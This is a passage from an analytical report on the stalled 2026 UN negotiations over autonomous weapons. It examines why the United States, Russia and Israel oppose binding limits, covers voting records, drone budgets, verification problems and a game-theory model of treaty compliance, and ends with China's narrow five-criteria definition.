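American landmine policy is a real example of this. In 2014 President Obama barred American forces from using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula. President Trump lifted that restriction in January 2020, and President Biden restored it in June 2022. Each change required only a decision by the administration in office. Throughout those years the United States remained bound by the Convention's 1996 rules on self-destructing mines, and even the permissive 2020 policy allowed only mines that destroy or deactivate themselves. The American military may have preferred such mines anyway, so those rules may not have been the reason. But any president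 who wanted to allow mines that the rules prohibit would first have had to withdraw from a treaty.

OpenAI seems to have worried about the same thing on a smaller scale. It said its Pentagon contract tied the use of its models to the autonomous weapons policies that existed at signing, so that later changes to those policies would not loosen the terms. A company can ask for such a term in a contract, but other governments have no similar way to hold the US to the current version of Directive 3000.09.

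### Why the opponents prefer Geneva

In September the American delegate called the Convention "the best and most credible forum" because the talks there bring together legal, military and technical expertise and because "all of the key countries" take part. Japan made a similar argument at the same meeting, asking for rules that "can command consensus" among parties that include the major players.

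This argument has some merit, because a rule on autonomous weapons that no large military accepts would protect few civilians. But the key countries are also members of the UN General Assembly and could send the same lawyers and engineers to New York. The two forums differ mainly in how they decide and what they discuss. The Assembly can decide by majority, and it includes the UN members outside the Convention, many of which want a treaty.

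The Assembly's agenda would also be wider. Human Rights Watch (2024) listed issues that states could consider there and that the Geneva talks had neglected, including ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race. This is an advantage for campaigners, but a government that wants to confine the subject to the conduct of attacks in war would see it as a reason to stay away, even if it kept its veto.

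The veto still seems to be Russia's main reason for preferring the forum, since its delegates speak about consensus more than about expertise. Panama told the September meeting that some governments had turned consensus into a veto. Human Rights Watch (2024) had named them in December 2024, writing that India, Israel, Russia and the United States had "exploited this process to repeatedly block" proposals for a binding instrument. The evidence is less clear for the United States, because it was willing to support resolutions in New York until 2025.

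### The votes in New York

The General Assembly has taken up autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023. Its First Committee votes on a draft, and the full Assembly votes again a few weeks later. The figures below are votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | For | Against | Abstained |
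| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | For | Against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | Against | Probably against |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | – | Against | Against | Against |

The vote totals depend partly on attendance, so they are less informative than the positions of the three governments. In 2024, Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada voted in the full Assembly after not voting in committee, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

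Russia opposed even the mildest of these texts. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. According to the United Nations record, Russia's delegate said Russia would vote against the whole draft and against several individual paragraphs, including the third and fourth. Those two paragraphs invited views from campaigners, scientists and industry and put the subject on the next year's agenda, but did not restrict any weapon. Russia was already trying to keep the subject in Geneva and limit outsiders' role in it.

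The United States changed sides in 2025. One of two possible explanations is that the resolutions had become more demanding. The 2024 resolution set up informal talks in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution called on the Convention's parties to complete their draft elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. But the campaign called this "a modest approach", since the resolution neither called for a treaty nor provided for more talks in New York. In 2023 the State Department could imagine a treaty after further groundwork, so it might have accepted such a resolution then.

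The other explanation is the change of president. On the same day in November 2025, the committee voted on a separate resolution about military AI in general. The United States had supported the previous year's version but voted against this one, objecting to global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia and Israel also opposed it, and 166 states supported it. Because the United States reversed its position on both resolutions at once, the administration was probably applying a general policy towards the UN and AI. The wording on autonomous weapons seems to have been a secondary reason at most.

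Israel moved from abstention to opposition at about the same time as the United States. It may have been following Washington, and it may also have disliked the growing emphasis on negotiation. No public explanation establishes which mattered more.

### Allies between the two sides

None of the large American allies voted against the 2026 resolution, but several shared Washington's reluctance about a treaty. The Guardian listed Britain, Japan and South Korea among the governments that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. All three had signed the 2022 text with the United States. In a paper for the Convention's 2025 meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) supported the process without committing to an outcome. It called the expert group's discussions "constructive and detailed" and credited the chair's draft text with much of the progress.

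The positions of France and Germany are less clear, because reporters put them among the supporters of a strict negotiating mandate in October and among those resisting a binding one in November. Their wording explains most of the contradiction. In September France had asked the preparatory meeting for "a new mandate to discuss a future instrument", while Germany hoped for consensus and did not mention a treaty. A government can ask for negotiations without asking for a treaty, and the instrument that both proposed with Britain in November left its legal force open. Their reported support for the October call is harder to explain, because the Guardian connected the call with a plan for a draft protocol within a year. Løvold attributes that plan to seven other states. France and Germany probably endorsed the general call for negotiations but not the seven states' terms. If they did endorse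 a protocol in October, they retreated within a month.

The Guardian's description of France as favouring a non-binding agreement probably goes too far, though it seems about right for Britain and Japan. France said that the September report could support a mandate that "bans completely autonomous weapons systems" and regulates systems with autonomous functions. This ban would be narrower than it sounds, because France has long distinguished between partly autonomous weapons and fully autonomous ones, which would act outside any human chain of command and which France says it does not want. A binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, with softer rules for everything else, would suit France well, and the hybrid document it wanted in the conference week could contain roughly that.

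### Ways around the veto

Panama reminded the September meeting that the Convention offers a way forward in Article 8, under which a majority of the parties can call a negotiating conference. A majority could therefore start talks over Russian or American objections, but it might not be able to conclude them. Under Article 8, such a conference adopts new protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and governments adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980. If Russia attended, it could argue that it had a veto there too.

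The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by vote, without consensus. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty, but never ratified it. The Assembly can also start negotiations on a new treaty, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted that treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

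Supporters could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did for cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots told governments in August 2026 that the choice of forum is "less important than starting the process itself", and that willing states should go ahead without the others. Going ahead without the United States is difficult for states such as France and Germany, because their armies operate alongside American forces and would have to do so under different rules.

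No treaty made in any of these ways could bind the United States, Russia or Israel without their consent, but it could still cause them practical trouble. Britain, for example, joined the treaty on cluster munitions in 2010 and had American stocks of the weapons removed from its territory, although the United States had not joined.

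## Military advantage and the fear of being the only side bound

The United States and Israel say openly that autonomy can make weapons more effective and spare civilians. Reporters and campaigners infer that the countries opposing limits want to develop these weapons without restriction. Another concern, which officials seldom voice directly, is that a country that kept to a treaty might have to fight one that ignored it.

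### The benefits that governments claim

Washington set out its fullest list of benefits for the expert group in April 2018, in the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018). The list has five entries, and a treaty would affect them very differently:

| Claimed benefit to civilians | An American example | Effect of limits on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions destroy or disable themselves | Anti-aircraft rounds that explode before they fall to the ground | None; supporters of a treaty want such features |
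| Commanders notice civilians | AI that searches hours of surveillance video | None, because people decide on the attack |
| Planners predict a strike's effects | Software that estimates collateral damage | None, for the same reason |
| Weapons find, select and attack targets | Submunitions that look for tanks and fire at each one | Depends on the target, area and duration |
| Troops have less need to shoot back at once | Guns that intercept incoming rockets and shells | Little, if the rules allow military targets such as missiles |

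Three of the five benefits therefore come from technology that a treaty would leave alone.

The argument about shooting back is that protecting soldiers can also protect civilians. Troops under fire have to respond at once and have little time to check who else is nearby. If a robot scouts ahead of them, or an automatic gun destroys the incoming shells, they can wait. Supporters of the technology more often claim simpler military benefits, which The Jerusalem Post lists as faster reactions, fewer human errors and less danger to soldiers.

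The United States continued to argue that autonomous weapons technology could have humanitarian benefits. Its *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) suggested that the expert group catalogue examples of these benefits, including automated attacks that "improve speed, precision, and accuracy". By November 2026 the US wording had become more confident. The 2018 paper mostly described what the technology "could" do, whereas the new working paper, which Edwards quotes, said that state practice "demonstrates" that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. Washington added that it would go against the Convention's humanitarian purposes "to hamper responsible innovation".

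Israel made the same claim in 2024, when it told the UN Secretary-General that such weapons "may serve both military necessity and humanitarian considerations", but it gave no examples. Russia has also argued in the expert group that highly automated weapons hit their targets more accurately.

### Whether the technology has spared civilians

The claim is best supported for guided weapons. The United States cites the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked for seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. But people chose that bridge as the target. Guiding a weapon accurately is different from selecting a target autonomously, and the 2018 paper barely acknowledges when it moves from one to the other.

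Its closest example to an autonomous weapon is the CBU-105, a cluster bomb whose submunitions use sensors to find armoured vehicles. This is clearly better than scattering unguided explosives over the same ground. But Human Rights Watch reported in 2015 and 2016 that a Saudi-led coalition had used the bomb in Yemen near where civilians lived, and that some submunitions had neither found a target nor destroyed themselves.

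Most of the evidence from Gaza and Iran concerns software that recommends targets to people. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine said officers often spent about twenty seconds checking a name, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. In 2018 the United States had expected such tools to free analysts for "tasks requiring human judgment". If +972's account is right, the software instead added targets to the list while officers spent less time checking each one.

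The scale was similar in Iran. The Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), reported that the US struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war. The Guardian also cited investigative reports that the American military wants to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, twenty officers working without a break would have 72 seconds for each decision.

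The 2018 paper's example of AI that could help commanders notice civilians was Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing surveillance video. Eight years later, Maven failed to flag the school in Minab. One disaster among thousands of strikes does not give an error rate, but the paper specifically expressed the hope that AI would help armies recognise buildings such as hospitals, and recognising a school is the same kind of problem.

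Even if the software makes each strike safer, the total harm can grow. If it halves the number of civilians killed per strike but lets an army strike three times as often, civilian deaths rise by half. Total harm can also fall, if commanders cancel attacks because they have better information. The result depends heavily on how many civilian deaths commanders are willing to accept. +972's sources said that officers in Gaza were at times allowed to kill fifteen or twenty civilians to reach one junior militant, and targeting software did not set that number.

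Evidence from Ukraine complicates both sides' arguments. UN human rights monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties than any other weapon in January 2025, and most of those drones had remote pilots. In May, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in the Kherson region amounted to crimes against humanity. The pilots could see whom they were attacking, so neither precision nor human control protected the victims. A drone would have spared them if it could attack only tanks, but not if it was set to attack any moving car.

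There is much less evidence of autonomous attacks. Stop Killer Robots names Ukraine as one place where armed forces now deploy weapons that attack autonomously, though these still seem to be rare. Washington's appeal to state practice is therefore reasonable for guns and missiles that intercept other missiles, but too little practice is on record to show anything about weapons that search for targets among civilians.

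### Jamming and the shortage of operators

The military case for autonomous weapons is easier to test than the humanitarian one. The pilot of a small attack drone sends commands and receives video by radio. As the drone descends, hills and buildings block the signal and jammers near the target drown it out, so the pilot often loses the video in the last few hundred metres. If software has already locked on to the target, the drone can continue without the pilot.

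Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raises the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The figures are rough, but at the midpoint of each range, an army would need about seven manually flown drones for every hit and fewer than two with guidance, which gives armies at war a strong reason to use it.

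Yet most of this benefit does not require an autonomous weapon as governments defined it in September, because a person still picks the target vehicle. Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, though the cable limits their range and sometimes snags. Jamming is a reason for full autonomy only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target, as could happen with a mobile missile launcher far behind the front.

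A stronger reason is that requiring a person to approve every attack limits how many drones each operator can supervise. If each approval takes thirty seconds and a hundred drones find targets at about the same time, one operator needs fifty minutes to approve them all, and many of the targets will have moved by then. Without the approvals, one person could launch all hundred. This matters most to an army that is short of soldiers or expects to face an enemy with more drones than it has.

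The Red Cross's proposals would leave part of this advantage intact because they would not require a person to approve each attack. An operator could still release a hundred drones against tanks within a limited area and time. But the proposals would forbid the drones from searching for infantry or ordinary lorries, which are among the most common targets of small drones in Ukraine. The rules could therefore greatly reduce an army's ability to attack ground troops, though they would have very little effect on its air defence.

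### What the three countries are building, buying and selling

The American programme has grown fastest, at least in requested funding. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field large numbers of expendable drones to counter China. It dissolved Replicator in late 2025 and moved the work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to Defense One (2026). The group received $225.9 million for fiscal year 2026, and the White House requested $54.6 billion for 2027, around 240 times as much.

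Most of that money is not for autonomous weapons in the UN's sense. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would pay for "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks the sum down:

| Purpose | Requested for fiscal 2027 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 32% |
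| Defences against unmanned systems | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Only the collaborative autonomy line is explicitly about autonomy, although some drones in the first line will probably have autonomous functions. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a larger total because it counts more of the Pentagon's spending on drones and counter-drone defences.

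Congress has not agreed to anything close to the full request. Officials had requested much of the money through reconciliation, a separate budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. One official said they try to fund fast-changing technology this way, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The regular spending bill from the House Appropriations Committee gives the group $1 billion. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still asking for about $50 billion through reconciliation, an amount that probably overlaps with the original request.

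During the week of the Geneva conference, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's own plan, *Defense, 2027*, moved nearly $69 billion of the requested one-off money into regular funding. Its priorities include drones, munitions and missile defence.

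The Pentagon seems determined to go ahead with autonomous weapons. In June, its technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke of giving up some expensive weapons for "low-cost autonomous weapons" if reconciliation failed (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). On 30 September, less than four weeks after the expert group finished its report, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and said the military needed "technological and military dominance on the battlefield for decades to come" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

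According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a Pentagon memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating and asked for a nominee to lead it by 7 January. The Pentagon uses "autonomous" loosely in the command's name, since the approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". When Hegseth predicted in October that the military would have "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and later millions, he was not necessarily talking about autonomous weapons either. A one-way drone that flies to coordinates chosen by a planner is closer to a cheap cruise missile. The American drone of this type, LUCAS, costs about $35,000, and the US stationed a squadron of them in the Middle East in December 2025.

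Russia publishes far less. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that the armed forces had received more than 1.5 million drones of all kinds in 2024, but the government gives no separate figure for autonomous ones. In September 2026 Rossiyskaya Gazeta wrote that Russia, like the United States, China and Japan, was developing systems to coordinate AI agents that gather intelligence, choose targets and can use weapons. The Russian government owns the newspaper, so the report is unlikely to be an exaggeration meant to discredit Russia, but it may overstate Russia's progress to impress readers.

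Russia may already have used an autonomous weapon. Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russian forces were flying a drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets using an Nvidia processor. Ukraine has an interest in publicising this, but it also had wreckage to examine. The parts indicate what the drone could do, but not whether it chose its own target on a given flight.

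Israel has exported its best-known autonomous weapon, the Harpy, since the 1990s. The Harpy circles until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it without an operator's approval. Buyers have included China, India, South Korea and Turkey. A later model, the Harop, normally has an operator who can choose the target or call off the attack. India used Harops against Pakistan in May 2025, and Pakistan said it had shot down 25 of them.

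Israel has more to lose commercially from a broad treaty than its size suggests. Its defence ministry reported record defence exports of almost $14.8 billion in 2024, nearly half of them missiles, rockets and air-defence systems. A badly drafted treaty might restrict air-defence systems that can fire automatically, though the limits proposed by the Red Cross would not. Like Russia, Israel publishes no budget for autonomous weapons.

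Russia's export interest appears weaker. SIPRI calculated in March 2025 that Russian arms exports had fallen by 64 percent between 2015–19 and 2020–24. Russian factories were supplying the war in Ukraine, and several former customers were buying elsewhere. The prospect of winning some customers back with cheap, combat-tested drones is only a possible motive for opposing limits, though the state exporter has advertised an export version of the Lancet loitering munition.

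### Why compliance would be hard to check

An inspector can count missiles or measure a warship's guns, but two drones can be physically identical and differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval. A technician might change that setting in a few minutes. Governments would be reluctant to show their targeting code to a rival, and an inspector who saw it would learn only what the drone was running that day.

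Investigators also struggle to tell after an attack whether a weapon acted autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator. Outsiders still do not know whether any of those drones chose its own target. Flight logs could settle such a question, but they belong to the army that owns the drone.

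Some rules would be easier to monitor than others. Sales brochures, training manuals and leaked test data could show that a weapon's target profile includes people. A manufacturer could build a time limit into the hardware. These methods would not provide reliable verification, and treaty supporters do not usually claim that they would.

The United States has only indirectly raised the concern that a treaty might restrain only some states. In 2023 a Breaking Defense reporter, summarizing a State Department reply, wrote that Washington feared a treaty would restrict useful technology for "those countries that actually comply". Washington came closest to stating the concern officially in its paper of 4 November 2026, where it argued that voluntary rules would avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the states that ratify a treaty.

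The Convention already partly addresses this fear. Under Article 7, a protocol binds the states that have accepted it in their relations with one another. If one of them fights a country that has not accepted the protocol, the protocol applies between them only if that country agrees to follow it and does so. The United States could therefore accept a protocol on autonomous weapons and still use the restricted weapons against a country that had stayed out, within the limits of general humanitarian law. Negotiators could change this rule for a new protocol, but the United States could veto the change.

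The harder case is an enemy that accepts the protocol and cheats, and military planners have good reason to take it seriously. Treaty law normally allows a state to suspend a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, but not humanitarian rules that protect people. A government might therefore remain bound while its enemy broke the rules, and under Article 9 it could not withdraw during the war.

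### A two-state example

In a hypothetical example, two rival states, A and B, have both accepted limits on autonomous weapons. Each can follow the limits or secretly ignore them. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number is better for that state.

| | B keeps the limits | B ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limits** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A ignores them** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

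If state B keeps the limits, state A gets a payoff of 5 by cheating and 4 by complying. If B cheats, A gets 2 by cheating and 0 by complying. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would get 4 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it describes what the opponents fear about a treaty that nobody can check.

Even imperfect verification can change the result. Let *p* be the chance that A discovers B's cheating early enough to respond in kind, which leaves both with 2. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 5 − 3*p*. Keeping the limits gives B 4, so cheating stops being worthwhile once *p* is above one third. If undetected cheating would win the war and was worth 10 instead of 5, the chance of discovery would have to exceed three quarters. Weak inspections may therefore be enough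 when breaking a rule would bring little military advantage, but not when it could decide a war.

Rules that limit only the use of the weapons would also help. If both states may develop them, store them and train with them, the victim of cheating can respond within weeks. Suppose this lowers the cheater's payoff from 5 to 3.5 and raises the victim's from 0 to 1.5. Each state then prefers to keep the limits if it trusts the other to keep them, and to cheat if it doesn't.

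Poison gas is a fairly close precedent. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use but not its possession and provided for no inspections, and many governments reserved the right to retaliate. The main powers in Europe kept large stocks throughout the Second World War but hardly used them against each other's armies. Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, both against opponents who could not retaliate with gas.

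A protocol built on that model would have to drop the Red Cross's proposed ban on developing weapons that target people, and it would need an exception that let a state retaliate. Supporters of the Red Cross proposal could reasonably object that soldiers and civilians should not lose protection because a government cheated.

Stigma changes the payoffs even without inspectors. Suppose lost allies, lost customers and protests at home take 1.5 off the payoff in the first table for any state that ignores the limits. Cheating against a state that complies then yields 3.5, less than the 4 from complying. Cheating against another cheat yields 0.5, slightly more than the 0 from complying. If the penalty rises above 2, complying is better whatever the other state does. But people can condemn a breach only if they find out about it, and some governments care much less about condemnation than others.

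The example fits the United States and Russia better than Israel, which has recently fought armed groups that would probably ignore a treaty. It also treats autonomy as all or nothing, while the actual proposals would not restrict most air defence.

Campaigners answer that rivalry has not prevented treaties before. The Future of Life Institute points out that states agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The second example only partly supports its argument, because the biological weapons treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, partly because it thought them of little military use, so it risked less by joining than it would by accepting limits on autonomous weapons, which it expects to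 be extremely useful.

### Interest and motive

Fear of being the only side bound can explain why a government would refuse to accept a protocol, but not why it would stop others from negotiating one. A government that mainly had this fear could also have proposed that the protocol take effect only after certain other states ratified it. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has such a condition, and it has not taken effect because some of the 44 states it names have not ratified it. No report of the Geneva talks mentions a similar proposal from the United States, Russia or Israel.

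Fear of stigma better explains why a state would block negotiations. A treaty among a hundred states could make these weapons harder to sell and to use alongside allies, even for countries that never joined. The United States had this effect in mind in 2018, when it asked governments to encourage innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" the technology.

The Associated Press story that ABC News carried gave the motive as the wish for a "freer hand" to develop autonomous weapons. The United States has described its own position similarly, though in friendlier words, saying that it opposes new bans partly because they would hamper innovation that it believes will save lives. It and campaigners disagree more about whether this innovation will save lives than about whether the United States wants to be free to pursue it.

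On the last scheduled day of the talks, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute said the states blocking progress were "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers", according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). American technology executives do have access to the Pentagon. When Hegseth announced the new command, he also named Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, a founder of the drone maker Anduril, among the directors of a project on the future of warfare. Hehir has shown who would gain from the opposition, but no published evidence connects these executives to the American delegation's instructions in Geneva.

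Spending was probably not the original cause of American opposition, because the United States rejected a binding treaty in 2021, before Replicator existed and more than four years before the $54.6 billion request. The drone programme may have helped harden the American position after 2023, but the administration changed in the same period, so the two influences are hard to separate.

Military and commercial interest alone does not seem to explain the opposition to binding limits. The United States, Russia and Israel are large arms producers, as Reuters pointed out in The Jerusalem Post, but so are France and Italy. France was nonetheless willing to consider some binding rules, and Italy joined the October call for a negotiating mandate. By SIPRI's figures for 2020–24, the United States accounted for 43 percent of the world's exports of major arms, France for 9.6 percent, Russia for 7.8 percent,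 Italy for 4.8 percent and Israel for 3.1 percent.

Ukraine is a more striking exception. It probably needs autonomous drones more urgently than any other country, but The Guardian counted it among the states that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This position may have carried little risk, because Russia was likely to block the protocol anyway, and Ukraine also depends on European governments that favour rules. Even so, Ukraine did not think it necessary to join the opponents while fighting a drone war.

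The evidence of Russia's motive is mostly circumstantial. Russia is fighting a war in which autonomy would be valuable, and in Geneva it objected even to the word "prohibitions". Igor Korotchenko, who edits a Russian defence magazine, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that it was pointless to expect agreements on limiting autonomous weapons while new wars kept breaking out. He is a commentator and was not explaining government policy. Russia's delegates also resist restrictions on other weapons and dislike outside scrutiny, so they might have taken the same position without a drone programme to protect.

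There is even less evidence of Israel's motives. It exports loitering munitions and air defences, has used AI-supported targeting on a large scale, and told the UN that autonomous weapons may meet a military necessity. These are good reasons to expect opposition, but Israel has not publicly explained how much they influenced its vote.

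## China's position

China makes and sells armed drones on a large scale, so it has much the same military and commercial reasons to resist limits as the United States, Russia and Israel. Yet since 2016 it has told the Convention's parties that it supports a binding protocol. Reports differ on China's position largely because the ban it favours would cover almost no weapon that anyone is building.

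### What the November reports support

None of the main reports from the conference lists China as an opponent, and the Reuters stories that The Straits Times and The Jerusalem Post carried do not mention China. They gave only examples of opponents, so China's absence is weak evidence that it was not one. Still, a reporter listing large military powers would probably have included China if diplomats had complained about it. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots also did not name China when she described the opponents to Edwards.

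According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian went further, reporting that China and Iran, along with European and NATO states, "expressed support or willingness for a new protocol". That could describe a government that wants a protocol or one that would merely not block one, and Bot Mutiny's summary quotes no Chinese delegate. Løvold's account of the final night does not mention China.

China had kept a low profile all year. Automated Decision Research names 25 of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's March session, and China is not one of them. The United Nations transcript records consensus on the group's September report, and China did not block that consensus or the one on the November decision.

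China's reputation as an opponent comes from its abstentions on resolutions about autonomous weapons and from its siding with Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting on the word "lethal". In 2024 Human Rights Watch listed it among the abstaining states and added that many of them were investing heavily in military AI. But Fortune (2021) had listed China among the countries "in favor of a ban", along with Austria and New Zealand. Both descriptions have some basis, because China favours a ban on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" but has defined them far more narrowly than Austria or New Zealand would.

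### The five criteria

China set out its definition in a position paper for the expert group in April 2018. A lethal autonomous weapons system, it wrote, has five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once it has started, nobody can stop it.
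- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills and maims regardless of the conditions, the situation or the target.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities in ways that exceed human expectations.

In a second paper in July 2022, China used the same five characteristics to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It suggested that governments could ban weapons that have all five, with the protocol on blinding lasers as a model. It also described "acceptable" weapons, which may be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. People must be able to suspend these weapons at any time, and the weapons must be able to comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions.

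This looks like the two-tier approach that most supporters of a treaty want, but China would ban only weapons that meet all five criteria. Edwards reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons whose workings and effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Either feature would be enough for a ban, so a drone that hunts infantry would be illegal even if its operator could recall it and its software never changed.

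China's ban would also add little to existing law. Humanitarian law already forbids weapons that cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians, which would include any weapon that met China's fourth criterion, indiscriminate effect. The American objection that new rules would repeat old ones therefore applies better to China's proposal than to the Red Cross's.

### A drone that hunts radars

Israel's radar-hunting drone, the Harpy, is a good test. China bought it in the 1990s and has since shown a very similar drone of its own, the ASN-301. The Harpy fits the definition that governments agreed in September 2026, but under China's criteria it fares as follows:

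| Criterion | How the Harpy works | Does it meet the criterion? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Its warhead destroys the radar and can kill the crew | Yes |
| Autonomy | It attacks without approval, but people plan the mission and choose the search area | Arguable |
| Impossibility of termination | The original model has no operator who can call off the attack, though its fuel runs out within hours | Probably |
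| Indiscriminate effect | It attacks only signals that match its stored list of radars | No |
| Evolution | The list does not change in flight | No |

China's ban would not cover the Harpy, for at least two reasons. The Harpy is also one of the less worrying autonomous weapons, because it attacks military radars, which few civilians operate. A drone set to attack any moving vehicle in a town would be more dangerous. It would be lethal, and with no radio link, nobody could stop it. A lawyer would very likely call its effects indiscriminate. China's ban would still not cover it if its recognition software stayed the same after launch. The software normally would stay the same, because an army cannot test a program that will rewrite itself during the mission.

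A manufacturer could avoid the ban just as easily by adding an abort command. The criteria describe something close to an uncontrollable weapon, which no army has an obvious reason to buy.

China's description of acceptable weapons is much more demanding. If nobody can recall a Harpy, people cannot suspend it "at any time", so it is not acceptable either. The same goes for the loitering munition over farmland, which even the Red Cross's additions would allow. The 2022 paper therefore leaves a large group of weapons between the two categories, and China has not said what should happen to them. A treaty that required every autonomous weapon to meet China's description of acceptable ones would be stricter than anything Ireland or Norway proposed in September. Chinese officials have never pressed for such a treaty, but a negotiator could begin to test how serious China is by quoting the paper.

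### Using a weapon and developing it

In April 2018, days after China submitted its first paper, its delegation said it wanted to negotiate a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would apply to use only. On the same day the Chinese air force published details of a competition to design intelligent drone swarms.

A ban on use would still let a government design, build, store and train with these weapons. The blinding laser protocol similarly allows governments to develop and make such lasers, though it prohibits transferring them as well as using them. A ban on using autonomous weapons would leave each side able to respond if the other cheats, but a government could also turn a large stock of permitted drones into forbidden ones by changing their software.

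Chinese officials talk about development in softer terms. In 2021 Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, told the previous Review Conference that "countries, especially great powers, should exercise restraint in developing AI weapon systems", the South China Morning Post reported. China repeated the call for restraint at the United Nations in October 2025. It has not said how much development would be too much, or which of its own programmes it has held back.

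Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, made a more sweeping remark to the Security Council. He said AI must remain under human control and stressed the need to prevent lethal autonomous weapons from emerging, according to a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, relayed by the cryptocurrency news site CoinGeek. Taken literally, this would also rule out developing such weapons. But if Ma was using China's own definition, his remark applied only to weapons that do not exist.

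### "When the conditions are mature"

China's fullest recent comment on an autonomous weapons treaty is in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). The delegate said China "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature", and that governments should first seek consensus on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the scope of the regulation.

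China's argument that a treaty would be premature is clearer than Washington's or Moscow's because it names what has to come first. The expert group has since done about half of that work. The September 2026 report contains a definition that China and everyone else accepted, which does not mention indiscriminate effects or weapons that learn in unexpected ways. Governments have not yet agreed on the scope, meaning which weapons to prohibit and which to restrict. But only China can say when it considers the conditions mature, so it could keep calling them immature indefinitely.

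In the weeks before the conference, China did not announce that conditions were mature for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In a speech on 8 October 2026, Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, set out four principles for military AI: human control, responsible use, "differentiated regulation" and inclusive consultation. "Differentiated regulation" probably refers to the division between acceptable and unacceptable weapons. Sun added that "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control". *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), the report of the speech in the state newspaper China Daily, does not mention a treaty on autonomous weapons.

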